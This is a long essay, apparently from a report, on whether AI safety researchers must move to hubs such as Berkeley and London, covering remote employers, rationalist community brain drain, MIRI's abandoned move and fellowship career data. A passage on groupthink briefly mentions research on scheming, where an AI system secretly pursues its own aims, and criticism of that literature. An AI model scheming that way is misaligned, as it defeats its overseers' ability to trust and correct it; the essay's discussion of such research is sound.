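Remote training is of limited use to people who don't want to move if every job afterwards is in a hub. EleutherAI is the clearest example of an AI safety employer that doesn't require a move. Its undated advertisement for interpretability researchers offers "100% remote, 100% online" work, at $100,000 to $150,000 a year for full-time staff. The advertisement was open to everyone from doctoral students wanting part-time work to senior researchers, and the possible duties included organising volunteers from the Discord server. EleutherAI was still fully remote in December 2026, but it had only 15 staff. Kairos, which gives San Francisco as its location, has also advertised for a "founding generalist" who could live anywhere.

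Both employers already run remote programmes or communities, so a remote colleague fits into how they work. Larger organisations have more often relaxed their location rules for temporary researchers, as MATS and OpenAI have for some fellows, but these fellowships are not permanent remote jobs.

Organisations that showed some flexibility in earlier years also tended to prefer people in the office. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, has said that it would consider summer fellows who couldn't relocate but preferred them to come, and one year it had a single fully remote fellow. FAR.AI, in the Bay Area, had a reputation for being open to remote work, though the evidence is mainly second-hand. When Conjecture announced itself in 2022, a reader asked whether it would hire remotely, because similar organisations seemed inflexible and people outside San Francisco and London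 needed somewhere to work. The announcement mentioned only a London location, though it invited people to submit Alignment Forum posts as job applications, so they could apply with writing they had done at home.

One undated tally of the 80,000 Hours job board gives a rough idea of where the jobs are. Of 112 roles in AI safety and policy, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London and 35 were elsewhere or remote. Even if all 35 were remote, they would be less than a third of the total. A job board also leaves out people who live on grants, which may be a more realistic way for Ruta to stay in Kaunas than a remote job.

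### When the best contributors leave

An advocate of moving could accept all this and still object that the best remote contributors leave. If a community keeps losing its strongest members to London and San Francisco, those who remain are the people employers there didn't want or who couldn't move. Online research would then look sufficient only because nobody compared it with the work of those who left. EleutherAI seems to fit this account, since Gao helped make the Pile and the evaluation toolkit and then went to OpenAI.

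The reply is that Gao had already done that work online. EleutherAI also built GPT-NeoX-20B online and released it a month before Conjecture opened. These projects were useful whatever their makers did next, and other researchers still use some of what came out of them. Anyone who judges an online community by where its members end up will miss this, because they will see several years of remote research as mere background to a later career in Berkeley.

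Even a part-time volunteer can do a lot of work remotely. Suppose Ruta volunteers from Kaunas for 10 hours a week for 18 months, then takes a job in London. She has worked about 780 hours from Kaunas, or nearly 20 full-time weeks, which is longer than the main MATS programme. If her code is good, moving doesn't make it less useful. Her move does weaken the claim that she could have had a whole career from home, but many people who defend online work claim only that it lets people contribute now.

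This reply works less well for the people she leaves behind. After the 2022 departures, EleutherAI's server became less active, and members who might have been content to stay online had fewer projects to join. When an online community's best members leave for hubs, it can become a worse substitute for moving for everyone else. EleutherAI recovered because Biderman stayed and found money, and because new people arrived, several of whom she had met through BigScience, another large collaboration. A smaller server with no one willing to spend a summer rebuilding it might not have recovered.

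## The case against drawing people out of other cities

EleutherAI's server lost much of its research when its leaders left for other organisations. Critics of drawing people to the Bay Area think the same thing happens to cities. They agree that online communities and local groups send people to the hubs, but they think this harms the places people leave, which lose the members who kept local groups going. The people who stay lose friends and then the motivation to build anything. Researchers who gather in a few cities may also start to think alike.

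The complaint began among rationalists, the community around LessWrong that tries to improve its members' reasoning, many of whom worry about AI. Most of the early evidence is about their local meetup groups, so it applies only indirectly to researchers.

### The Berkeley dispute

Sarah Constantin's *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017) described Berkeley's rationalists as a warm refuge for people who didn't fit in elsewhere. She was glad of that, but thought the group was bad at projects aimed at the outside world.

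Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist in New York, replied in *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture?* (2017) that this made the harm to other cities much worse. He wrote that many of the best people were leaving and "hollowing out" their local communities because they thought those communities existed to supply Berkeley. Then, if Constantin was right, they settled into a culture of living well and stopped trying to save the world. Mowshowitz admitted that people who lived in Berkeley could judge her account better than he could. One reader, Raymond Arnold, who was driving across the country to move to Berkeley, said that on every visit he had felt a buzz that made saving the world seem a normal thing to attempt, and that it had changed his life.

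A commenter on Mowshowitz's post wrote that "the recruitment to Berkeley was very aggressive", and that people sometimes treated anyone who wasn't about to move as not worth talking to. Evan Gaensbauer, an organiser in Vancouver, quoted the comment in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018), but misattributed it to Mowshowitz in a later follow-up. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint, telling Gaensbauer that people kept trying to recruit him and his wife, most recently the day before, despite the many articles he had written against it.

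Gaensbauer collected accounts from several cities. Melbourne had what he considered the strongest rationalist community outside the Bay Area, with its own charities, start-ups and shared houses. Then a whole generation of its members left at once. Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, told him she was uneasy about this. Seattle lost at least six members in under two years, including organisers, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. In New York, according to Mowshowitz, most of the leading rationalists left for Berkeley and the community collapsed for years. After it recovered, another two important members left and it almost lost its only meeting space.

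These are organisers' recollections, with few numbers. All three communities survived, although Gaensbauer had heard of others that fared worse and thought Melbourne had been lucky. He also argued that the flow couldn't last, because local groups were losing leaders faster than they could train new ones. Some cities seem to have avoided the problem. In 2020 a member of Berlin's group could think of only one person who had left for Berkeley, to join OpenAI, but several who had moved to Berlin because of its rationalists.

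One of Gaensbauer's readers objected to Mowshowitz's word "raiding" because people choose to move. The reader thought an AI researcher in Japan, for example, would probably achieve more by joining an existing group, most of which were in the Bay Area, than by trying to start one at home. But the reader suspected that each new arrival gains less as a hub fills up, and that people who weren't going to work on AI might do better to stay and build up another city. The reader therefore accepted much of the complaint about ordinary meetup members, but still thought AI safety researchers should move.

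### The people who stay

In Vancouver, the problems came mostly from people who hadn't left. Several members attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality around 2013 and came home in awe of Berkeley, but as Canadians they couldn't easily settle in the United States. According to Gaensbauer, their ambition turned into depression, and they agreed that nobody could build anything like Berkeley at home.

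Mowshowitz described how expecting to lose people can stop someone from building a community. He said he would put work into New York if he could see a way to stop Berkeley from taking the results. A New Yorker who hosted the city's meetups at home said it was very hard to lose friends again and again, and quoted another rationalist's fear of having wasted ten years on friendships with people who then moved away. The host couldn't recommend investing heavily in the community to anyone who didn't want to move, but thought that most people who had already invested heavily would be happier in Berkeley.

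Rationalists in Vancouver may have had too rosy a view of Berkeley. One reader told Gaensbauer that people in Berkeley also felt depressed after the workshops, and that the thriving community he envied existed only while a workshop was on. He accepted that he and many other visitors had judged the city by its most exciting weeks. The mood in Vancouver improved after members stopped comparing themselves with Berkeley and worked on their own group. Within six months, the number of rationalist shared houses there had grown from two to four. A New Yorker came back from a workshop wanting to improve the weekly meetup, which soon had new members and a second venue. This person added that people also moved from the Bay Area to New York, including their wife and several of their best friends.

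Some of the harm to people who stay may therefore come from exaggerating what they are missing. Online communities can add to the exaggeration when most of their posts and news come from one city. But the New York host lost friends who moved away, and a more accurate picture of Berkeley wouldn't have brought them back.

### One hub or several

Critics of concentration disagree about what to aim for instead. One reader, replying to Gaensbauer, suggested that hub sizes should roughly follow a power law, with a few large hubs, more medium ones and many small ones. In the simplest version, a largest hub of 400 people would be followed by hubs of 200, 133 and 100. The reader feared that the movement had one or two very big hubs and then groups about a hundredth of the size, and wanted more support for medium-sized hubs.

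Another reader answered that surveys showed plenty of medium-sized hubs. A 2020 survey of effective altruists had about 100 respondents in the Bay Area, 80 in London and 50 in Oxford, a more even spread than the power law would give. The first reader accepted the survey data but noted that a survey counts a casual member and a full-time organiser equally. A city could keep most of its members and still lose most of its activity if its busiest people moved.

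*The rationalist community's location problem* opened that debate in September 2020. The same MIRI employee wrote both it and *Location Discussion Takeaways*. The pandemic had broken up many of Berkeley's shared houses and work had gone remote, so a coordinated move looked possible for once. Many readers argued for a favourite city. One suggested leaving Berkeley alone and building a second hub for people it didn't suit. Another replied that New York had long been a second hub, but that the community had probably never had enough people or commitment to sustain several.

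That person was more hopeful about student groups at leading universities, where new students arrive every year and graduates are expected to leave. Losing a professional who moves from Austin to the Bay Area is less expected. By this reasoning, a university group or a remote course can send people to a hub with little harm because its organisers plan for them to leave, while a city's meetup group depends on people staying.

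A separate question on LessWrong that October, *One hub, or many?*, asked whether concentration had been good overall, given the brain drain in cities that might have become hubs. One person answered that a single hub is best for friendships, but many small hubs are better for spreading ideas and finding new ones, because members meet a wider variety of people and problems. A reader of *Location Discussion Takeaways* similarly wrote that having every organisation in one place helps with doing the work, while healthy groups near every major university help with recruitment. The MIRI employee advised the community to stay in the Bay Area but do more for places such as Prague, which EU citizens can move to more easily.

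Habryka credited the revival of LessWrong to his friendship with the reader who drew that distinction. That reader had begun the work while living in Austin, and flew to gatherings to see people. Moving to the Bay Area in October 2016 made the rest of the work much easier, but they weren't sure video calls would have failed. So the revival is weaker evidence for moving than Habryka's account suggests.

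### MIRI's plan to leave

MIRI came close to leaving the Bay Area in 2021. That May it announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that it was moving "with high probability". It mainly wanted a place where researchers could think unusually clearly, and was looking for a quiet campus of at least 20 acres, near nature but within driving distance of a city.

After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had a list of 30 promising areas and two favourites. Bellingham, a town of 90,000 in Washington State between Seattle and Vancouver, has homes that cost about 40% as much per square foot as those in Berkeley. Peekskill, on the Hudson, has 24,000 people and is a little over an hour by train from New York City. MIRI could imagine a chain of rationalist communities along that railway line.

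Readers worried about hiring. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, thought both towns were too far from a major city. People with working partners would be especially hard to recruit, because both partners would need jobs in the same area.

By the end of June MIRI had dropped its plan to move. It was less sure of its research strategy than before, and it didn't want to pay for a big move based on a guess about what MIRI would look like in two to five years. Bellingham now seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

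MIRI's decision to stay is poor evidence against the critics, because it had not been trying to help the cities its staff came from, and a successful move would have given people another place to leave home for. Critics may find more support in another part of the announcement, where MIRI said it would try to rely less on its Berkeley office over the following year and expected some staff to live elsewhere.

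The 2022 proposal to centre American effective altruism on the East Coast called for people starting new programmes and organisations to stop choosing the Bay Area by default, which is easier than moving an existing organisation. But it made an exception for AI safety work already based there, so critics of that field's concentration still had the hardest case to make.

### Why Gaensbauer changed his mind

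By July 2022 Gaensbauer had changed his mind about much of what he wrote in 2018, mainly because work on aligning AI had become more urgent and companies were developing the most advanced AI overwhelmingly in the Bay Area (*Changes in Community Dynamics*, 2022). He still thought that a wider spread of people would be better, other things being equal, but he had come to think that reorganising the whole community would take too much effort away from AI alignment. He was probably less confident of this, he wrote, than many others were.

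He still thought the harm happened, but he changed his mind about how much it mattered. He said he hadn't organised a local group for a few years and didn't know much about how people outside the Bay Area now felt, but his impression was that they resented it less. He also thought more people were moving, because effective altruism was now bringing them to the Bay Area from all over the world. He still worried that hubs could take organisers faster than local groups replaced them.

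In 2018, the reader who wanted more medium-sized hubs had conceded that people who expected very powerful AI soon might want to use up whatever was available, even if that left fewer options later. In a separate exchange that year, Mowshowitz asked whether work on existential risk required people to neglect everything else, or whether they could and should do both. He seemed to favour doing both, since money wasn't really short and nobody could be sure when powerful AI would arrive or what would help. If powerful AI takes fifteen years to arrive, the people that a local group would have trained may matter more than the few who left early.

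A reader in Philadelphia reluctantly gave a different reason for doubting that people leaving harms a city. They had argued that people who could stay motivated online should refuse to move, so that someone in another city who failed a university entrance exam would still have ambitious people nearby. Now they were no longer sure that the few people working on interesting projects in Philadelphia did much for anyone else at the meetups. If that doubt was justified, a city could lose its most active members without much effect on the others. But this was one person's experience, and they were tired of Philadelphia. In Gaensbauer's accounts of Seattle and New York, local meetings did suffer badly when the organisers left.

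### Groupthink

Concentrating a field in one place can harm it even if the cities people leave do well. In the 2020 discussion, one reader called a single hub a possible single point of failure, because one harmful idea or bad social norm could spread through the whole community. The hub would also absorb the biases of the society around it, and outsiders could attack it more easily. The reader thought being close to the place shaping the future was a huge advantage, but wanted several hubs, partly so that more ways of thinking could survive.

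Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (late 2025) applies this worry to AI safety research. Transformer is a news outlet that covers AI, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the article, Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small circle of similar donors also funds training programmes such as MATS and ARENA. Researchers and funders work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and many are friends, housemates or partners. As a result, a few ideas can dominate the field without much challenge.

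One example in the article is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail how a trained model computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. University researchers in language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods because they ignored the academic literature. Another example is research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Critics in a 2025 paper noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find it. They compared the risk of bias with the failures of ape language research about 50 years ago.

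These examples are better evidence that the field is insular than that geography is the cause. The same people also share funders, training programmes and online forums. A researcher in Kaunas who learned the field on LessWrong and applies to the same donors could easily hold the same views as one in Berkeley. The article attributes much of the insularity to the field's separation from universities and peer review. Living in a hub doesn't rule out dissent, either, since Hendrycks dissents and his organisation is in San Francisco.

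Insularity also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for his new team, said it was much easier to take someone he knew than to check a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research in London, said that even the fastest conference takes three months to publish work, which he likened to three years elsewhere. If the field spread out and submitted more of its work to outsiders, it would lose some of that speed.

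One reply to the groupthink worry is that the field already has more than one centre. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an undated forum post, says that the British and Bay Area movements have distinct identities and priorities, and that the resulting debate improves both movements' work. The post uses this to argue for more centres, but it could also suggest that concentration in two places does less damage than critics fear. The post gives no examples of disagreements between the two. Transformer's article treats London and the Bay Area as parts of the same problem, because personal and professional ties overlap in both.

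### Shared offices in more cities

The post proposes opening shared offices for AI safety work in more cities. It calls these offices "hubs", although one office would not make a city a hub in the way London is. It lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the main centres, and Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with plenty of technical talent but no such office.

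An office could house new organisations, independent researchers, students and people working remotely for employers elsewhere. It could also host local events and give university groups a base. The critics of 2017 and 2018 asked people in Berkeley to recruit less aggressively. This proposal would instead give people outside the hubs somewhere to work.

The author's main reason is that mid-career professionals often can't move, even if they are convinced that AI is an urgent danger. A 45-year-old engineer in Denver with a mortgage and children at school may give up on changing careers if every job requires moving to San Francisco. Potential founders can also be unable to move, and any organisation they start locally would create jobs for others. The author also expects people working in a wider range of places to bring more varied ideas. People who already work remotely would get company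 and a quieter place to concentrate.

The post gives four arguments against its own proposal. Setting up an office well takes a lot of time from people who could do other valuable things. It is also hard to justify an office in a city with no AI safety community, and hard to grow a community without an office. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* (2026) describes one way around this, in which founders from elsewhere found local partners in Singapore and Lisbon. Offices are expensive too, though the author thinks AI safety generally isn't short of money.

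The remaining objection is that offices elsewhere might keep people away from the main hubs, where they would achieve more. How much this matters depends on what the users would have done without the office. Suppose 20 people use a new office in Denver, and each would do twice as much useful work in Berkeley. Count one person's work in Denver as one share. If 15 of them would never have moved and would otherwise have done no AI safety work, while the other 5 would have gone to Berkeley, the field gains 15 shares and loses 5. If the numbers are reversed, it gains 5 shares and loses 15. An office that mainly serves settled professionals is therefore easier to defend than one full of recent graduates who were about to leave anyway.

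## What career records show about who moves

Whether an online community keeps people from moving to a research hub depends on how many of its members were about to move. Career records are the obvious place to look for that number. Several programmes have followed what their participants went on to do, but none has published where those people lived both before and after the programme, so the records show who entered the field but not who moved.

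Someone who calls online communities feeders for the hubs may be making any of three claims:

1. Most researchers now in hubs first took part online (a high feeder share).
2. Many of the people who take part online later move to a hub (a high conversion rate).
3. Online participation makes people move who would otherwise have stayed where they were.

### Feeder share and conversion rate

A forum can have a high feeder share and a low conversion rate. For example, suppose 500 AI safety researchers work in Berkeley, and 400 of them first took part in the field through a forum. The forum's feeder share is 400 out of 500, or 80%. If 20,000 people have taken part in the forum over the years, its conversion rate is 400 out of 20,000, or 2%.

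Both fractions have the same 400 people on top, so they are tied together:

feeder share × researchers in the hub = conversion rate × people who took part online

A small field with a large online audience therefore can't have a high conversion rate, even if all of its researchers began online. A small remote programme can have a high conversion rate but supply few of a hub's researchers. If 10 of the 20 people on an online course moved to Berkeley, the course would have a 50% conversion rate but would have supplied only 2% of the 500 researchers there.

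BlueDot Impact reports more than 10,000 alumni, and Ryan Kidd's highest estimate is that 4,000 people work full-time in AI safety. Even if all 4,000 had taken a BlueDot course and worked in a hub, no more than roughly 40% of BlueDot's alumni could have moved to a hub for this work. Using the 2025 count of about 1,100 people at dedicated organisations lowers the ceiling to about 11%. The true rate must be well below either figure, because many people in the field live elsewhere or never took a BlueDot course.

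BlueDot also advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500 people, more than twice the 2025 count. BlueDot may be including jobs outside AI safety organisations or counting only some graduates. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, pointed out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that BlueDot does not define these roles, give a denominator or explain its method.

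Neither fraction shows what caused the moves. Perhaps 300 of the 400 former forum members in Berkeley were already graduate students there and would have stayed whatever they read online. If so, the forum could account for at most 100 of them, but the feeder share would still be 80%. Careers like those of EleutherAI's founders show only that the route exists.

### Clay's records of 647 fellows

The largest set of career records in the field is in Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* Clay manually reviewed the profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning ones he thought could lead straight to a job. Besides MATS, they include GovAI, a fellowship in AI governance, and ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. He found people through LinkedIn and noted which other AI safety fellowships they had done before or after.

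| Fellowship | People in the data | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos Network | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
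| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

The rows add up to 665 rather than 647, probably because some people did two of the nine fellowships and appear in both rows. 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

Clay was surprised that only 12.4% of fellows had done an earlier fellowship, and took this to mean that most come from outside the usual series of programmes. ERA looked more like an early step, because its fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before. MATS had the reverse pattern, which fits its reputation as one of the most selective programmes.

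He also counted links between pairs of programmes. MATS had 13 links with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. On the governance side, GovAI had 13 links with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos.

Thirteen of the 218 MATS alumni in the data, or 6%, also took part in SPAR. Clay counted links in both directions, so the 13 may include people who joined SPAR after MATS, and the share who went from SPAR to MATS is at most 6%. Nine alumni had links with AI Safety Camp, which brings the total for the two remote programmes to 22 people, or 10%, if nobody did both.

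The 6% is also a poor guide to a SPAR mentee's chances of getting into MATS. Calculating those chances would require dividing by the number of SPAR mentees, and SPAR had 309 in the autumn 2025 round alone. The 6% doesn't measure how many of them moved permanently either.

The real share of MATS fellows who began in remote programmes may be higher than in Clay's data. He expected people to leave less competitive programmes off their LinkedIn profiles, and a part-time remote project is easy to omit after MATS. The link counts are also rough. There are nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 IAPS alumni in the table did any other fellowship, so some of the linked people must be missing from the IAPS row.

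Clay estimated that the 218 alumni he found were between a third and a half of the total. One reader noted that MATS claimed 446 alumni, and suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and no longer mentioned MATS. If so, Clay's finding that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety is probably too high. He produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety, and called it directional. About 30 fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

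What LinkedIn doesn't record is a larger problem for the question of moving. Hardly anyone lists years of reading LessWrong or answering questions on a Discord server. Any number of the 567 people without an earlier fellowship, from none to all, could have started on a forum, so Clay's data are compatible with almost any share of people coming through online communities as a whole. He also did not report where anyone lived.

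### What the programmes know about their alumni

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* tracks the 342 people BlueDot offered places on an online course in 2022. BlueDot judged from their applications that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for them online and surveyed them, and concluded that 123 (36%) were now working on AI safety roughly full-time.

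One cohort of one online course may therefore have supplied a large part of the field. The 123 would be about 31% of the field's 2022 total, or 11% of its 2025 total. These percentages are the closest available to a measured share of people who came through an online course, but they cover the whole field rather than the hubs. They are also probably too high, because BlueDot may have counted students and independent researchers whom the field-wide totals leave out.

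BlueDot was more cautious about whether its course caused people to enter the field. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20, about 6% of the 342, had shown no such interest, and BlueDot thought most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. BlueDot didn't reliably track attendance that year, so some of the 342 may have done little of the course.

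Holton and Yagudin, who evaluated AI Safety Camp for the consultancy Arb, reached a similar figure by a different method. They looked up the publications of 101 people who had attended three online camps. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project and its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin judged that the camp had plausibly changed the direction of the eight (7.9% of the 101) who had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field. Their overall estimate was 5% to 10%. The camp's organisers commissioned the work, and Arb's directors are former participants.

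They also named some of the researchers the camp had helped to produce. Fabien Roger was at Redwood in Berkeley, and Lucius Bushnaq was at Apollo in London. Alex Mallen was at EleutherAI, which has no office, and Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, was doing a doctorate in Bristol. These four examples aren't a representative sample, but they show that researchers produced by an online camp don't necessarily work in a hub.

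The public evidence for SPAR is thinner. In 2026 its parent organisation, Kairos, reported that a "shallow retrospective" had found around 80 people working full-time at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, which also include a fellowship for university organisers. Kairos trained more than 600 people in its first year, so 80 would be about 13% of them. The real percentage could be lower, because Kairos had taken on many more people by the time it counted, or higher, because a quick search misses some people with such jobs and recent participants may still be looking for work.

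ARENA reports where its participants came from but not where they went afterwards. The 26 people who finished its London course in June 2026 came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. ARENA had advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board, in established AI safety channels and to its own mailing list, so most of them probably had some online contact with the field before they applied. Its feeder share would therefore be high largely because of how it recruits.

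Six of the 26 ended the ARENA course with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, so the course did not lead to them. Another six were still in hiring processes, two of which ARENA credited to time spent in the LISA office.

In 2024, 72 people answered a MATS survey, 46% of the alumni from its first four programmes, and 78% of them were doing alignment research, either for an organisation or independently. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey. They most often said MATS had improved their research skills or strengthened their résumé, but MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. MATS reported what work alumni were doing but not where they lived.

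The closest record of where people lived covers the fellows who stayed on after the main programme in spring 2024. MATS reported that of the 36 people in that four-month extension, about 45% worked at the LISA office in London, 11% (about four people) in Berkeley and 45% remotely. The remote fellows mostly cited visas and personal reasons. Some were already in the United States but preferred to work outside Berkeley.

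MATS contacted 18 of these fellows about five months after the extension. A third were doing independent research, 22% were in doctoral programmes, and three had no job. An independent researcher with a grant can live almost anywhere, so these outcomes don't show who was in a hub. The records do show that about half of a highly selected group did not stay in a hub office for the few months after the main programme, when MATS was still supporting them. Fellows in 2026 face a larger field and may choose differently.

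### How someone could test the cause

Thomas-Walters looked at what 17 talent programmes, including all five of these, publish about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking the participants.

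Her concern is a selection effect. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part for no stipend at all. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated are the likeliest to have found a way into the field anyway. Kidd, too, thinks junior researchers would move to a hub without MATS. Earlier involvement doesn't seem to help much with selection either, since the number of kinds of prior AI safety activity an applicant listed barely predicted whom mentors ranked in MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*

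One proposal is to compare applicants who only just got into a programme with those who only just missed. Programmes score their applicants, and those scores are noisy, so people just above and just below the cut-off should be similar. If more of the accepted group are working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. To study relocation, a programme would also have to record which city each person lived in when they applied and 18 months later.

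Suppose that a programme follows 100 applicants just above its admission cut-off and 100 just below, none of whom lived in a hub when they applied. After 18 months, 30 of the accepted group live in a hub, as do 25 of the rejected group. The programme's annual report could correctly list 30 alumni who had moved, but the programme would have caused about five of those moves.

Most cohorts are too small to compare borderline applicants who were accepted with those who were rejected, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, replied that the three best participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that the rejected group would include nobody comparable to those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest people are also the most likely to enter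 the field without help.

Kidd repeated his point that MATS mainly speeds people up. Thomas-Walters thought the same design could measure this, because researchers can record how long each person took to get a first job. But speeding up a move is different from causing one that would not otherwise have happened. If an organiser would have left anyway, their city may lose them only a year or two sooner.

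A move's effect on the field also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If Ruta moves from Kaunas for a post that someone already in Berkeley would have filled, her move doesn't add a researcher to the field there unless the other person finds AI safety work too. None of the audited programmes has published anything on this.

The comparison works only for programmes that turn people away. Anyone can join a forum or an open Discord server, so there are no rejected applicants to follow. Measuring the effect of an open community would require finding similar people who never joined, which is much harder, and nobody seems to have tried.

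### Where the jobs are

If online participants move to hubs, they mostly do so for jobs, so the location of vacancies is a useful check. In an undated tally of the 80,000 Hours job board, 54% of AI safety and policy roles were in San Francisco and 14% were in London. These figures are best treated as historical. It isn't clear whether the San Francisco figure includes Berkeley, and counting vacancies gives extra weight to organisations that were growing at the time.

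Nobody seems to have published a newer count by city. The largest recent analysis, Weronika Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), covers the same job board from March 2023 to March 2026 but sorts the postings by skill and type of employer. The postings came from 540 organisations, with 645 from AI companies, 440 from nonprofits, 386 from public institutions and 229 from universities. She left the rest, more than half, out of these categories.

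Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, which both have offices in the hubs, posted 253 and 215 jobs, together 13% of all the postings. Anthropic also hires in other cities, so even these postings don't give an exact count of hub jobs. The 229 university postings suggest some jobs outside the hubs, since universities are much more widely spread, but Żurek did not list where they were.

Job boards also leave out many jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* says its board is not a comprehensive list of AI jobs, and Żurek expects senior posts to be especially underrepresented because organisations often fill them privately. Some people move to a hub for unadvertised jobs.

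The number of junior jobs also limits how many people could move to hubs after taking part online. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected 69 open roles directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four roles, were open to people early in their careers. These organisations are a small part of the field, but an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026, and many of them will have no hub job to move to, even if they want to move.

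### Safety papers from outside the ecosystem

Publication records include many researchers who never went through a fellowship or a job board. An automated count from 2026 covered 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The share of accepted papers classified as AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

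The compilers then searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to one of them. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one. The listed institutions were publishing more every year, but most of the growth came from papers with no connection to them. The compilers estimated they had missed about 10% of the connections, too few to change this result.

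The count sorts papers by institution and funder, so a paper from outside the ecosystem can still come from a hub. A Stanford doctoral student with ordinary university funding would count as an outsider despite living in the Bay Area, and so would a student at Imperial College London. The count therefore doesn't show that most safety research now happens away from Berkeley and London.

Work done outside the hubs can still count as part of the ecosystem. Mila is a tracked organisation based in Montreal, outside both hubs, and it led 46 of the safety papers, about as many as MATS (48) or Google DeepMind (42). The compilers also credited papers to fellowships such as MATS and SPAR when authors only thanked them in the acknowledgements, so a SPAR mentee who did all the work from Kaunas would appear inside the ecosystem. If the same person wrote a paper with colleagues at a local university and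 no outside help, it would be outside both the ecosystem and the hubs.

Someone could instead count the cities of authors' institutions, which papers usually list on the first page. This would show how much conference research comes from places without a cluster of AI safety employers, though authors don't always live near their institutions. It would also leave out preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, which make up a large part of AI safety research and are often easiest for researchers without an institution to publish.

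## How remote work does and does not lead to job offers

Ruta can publish a forum post or a preprint from Kaunas as easily as from Berkeley. A job offer is harder to get from Kaunas, because someone at the organisation has to trust that a person they have never met will do good research. Newcomers usually earn that trust gradually. They publish work, an experienced researcher works with them and later recommends them, and then a residential fellowship or an employer takes them on. Ruta can stay at home until somebody offers her a place if most of this can happen online, but otherwise she may have to move before anyone will trust her.

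### Why employers want a reference they can trust

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI safety nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and government bodies. They knew of many talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so an organisation with money for another salary may still be unable to take on a beginner. Some large organisations instead had spare supervisors but faced internal limits on hiring.

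Most of the organisations therefore look for people who can work with little supervision, and they feel they can't risk a mistake. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a calibrated reference, which is a recommendation from someone whose standards they already know and trust. Teichman found that employers learned far more from such references than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

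Suppose two people each write that Ruta is among the five best researchers they have supervised. One is her head of department, whose former students nobody in Berkeley has met. The other has already recommended three people to the Berkeley employer she is applying to, and all three did well there. The employer can judge how much the praise means only in the second letter.

None of this requires Ruta to live near the person who recommends her. But trusted referees are mostly the same senior researchers who are short of time, so the shortage of supervisors limits the number of good references as well as the number of jobs.

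Teichman calls his findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations, and fewer of the interviews were about governance. The conclusion also suits MATS, whose programme gives people mentors and references. But employers have little reason to mislead MATS about how they hire, and the 2026 application data allow a partial check.

### Earning a reference from home

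In its advice to applicants, MATS suggests joining remote programmes such as SPAR and publishing research online, partly to "cultivate strong references". A post can help someone get a strong reference if it leads to a working relationship. An established researcher might comment on Ruta's post, then read a draft of her next one, then run a small experiment with her. When they first comment, the researcher knows only that she can write a good argument, but during the experiment they learn how she reacts when a result makes no sense, which they can describe in a reference.

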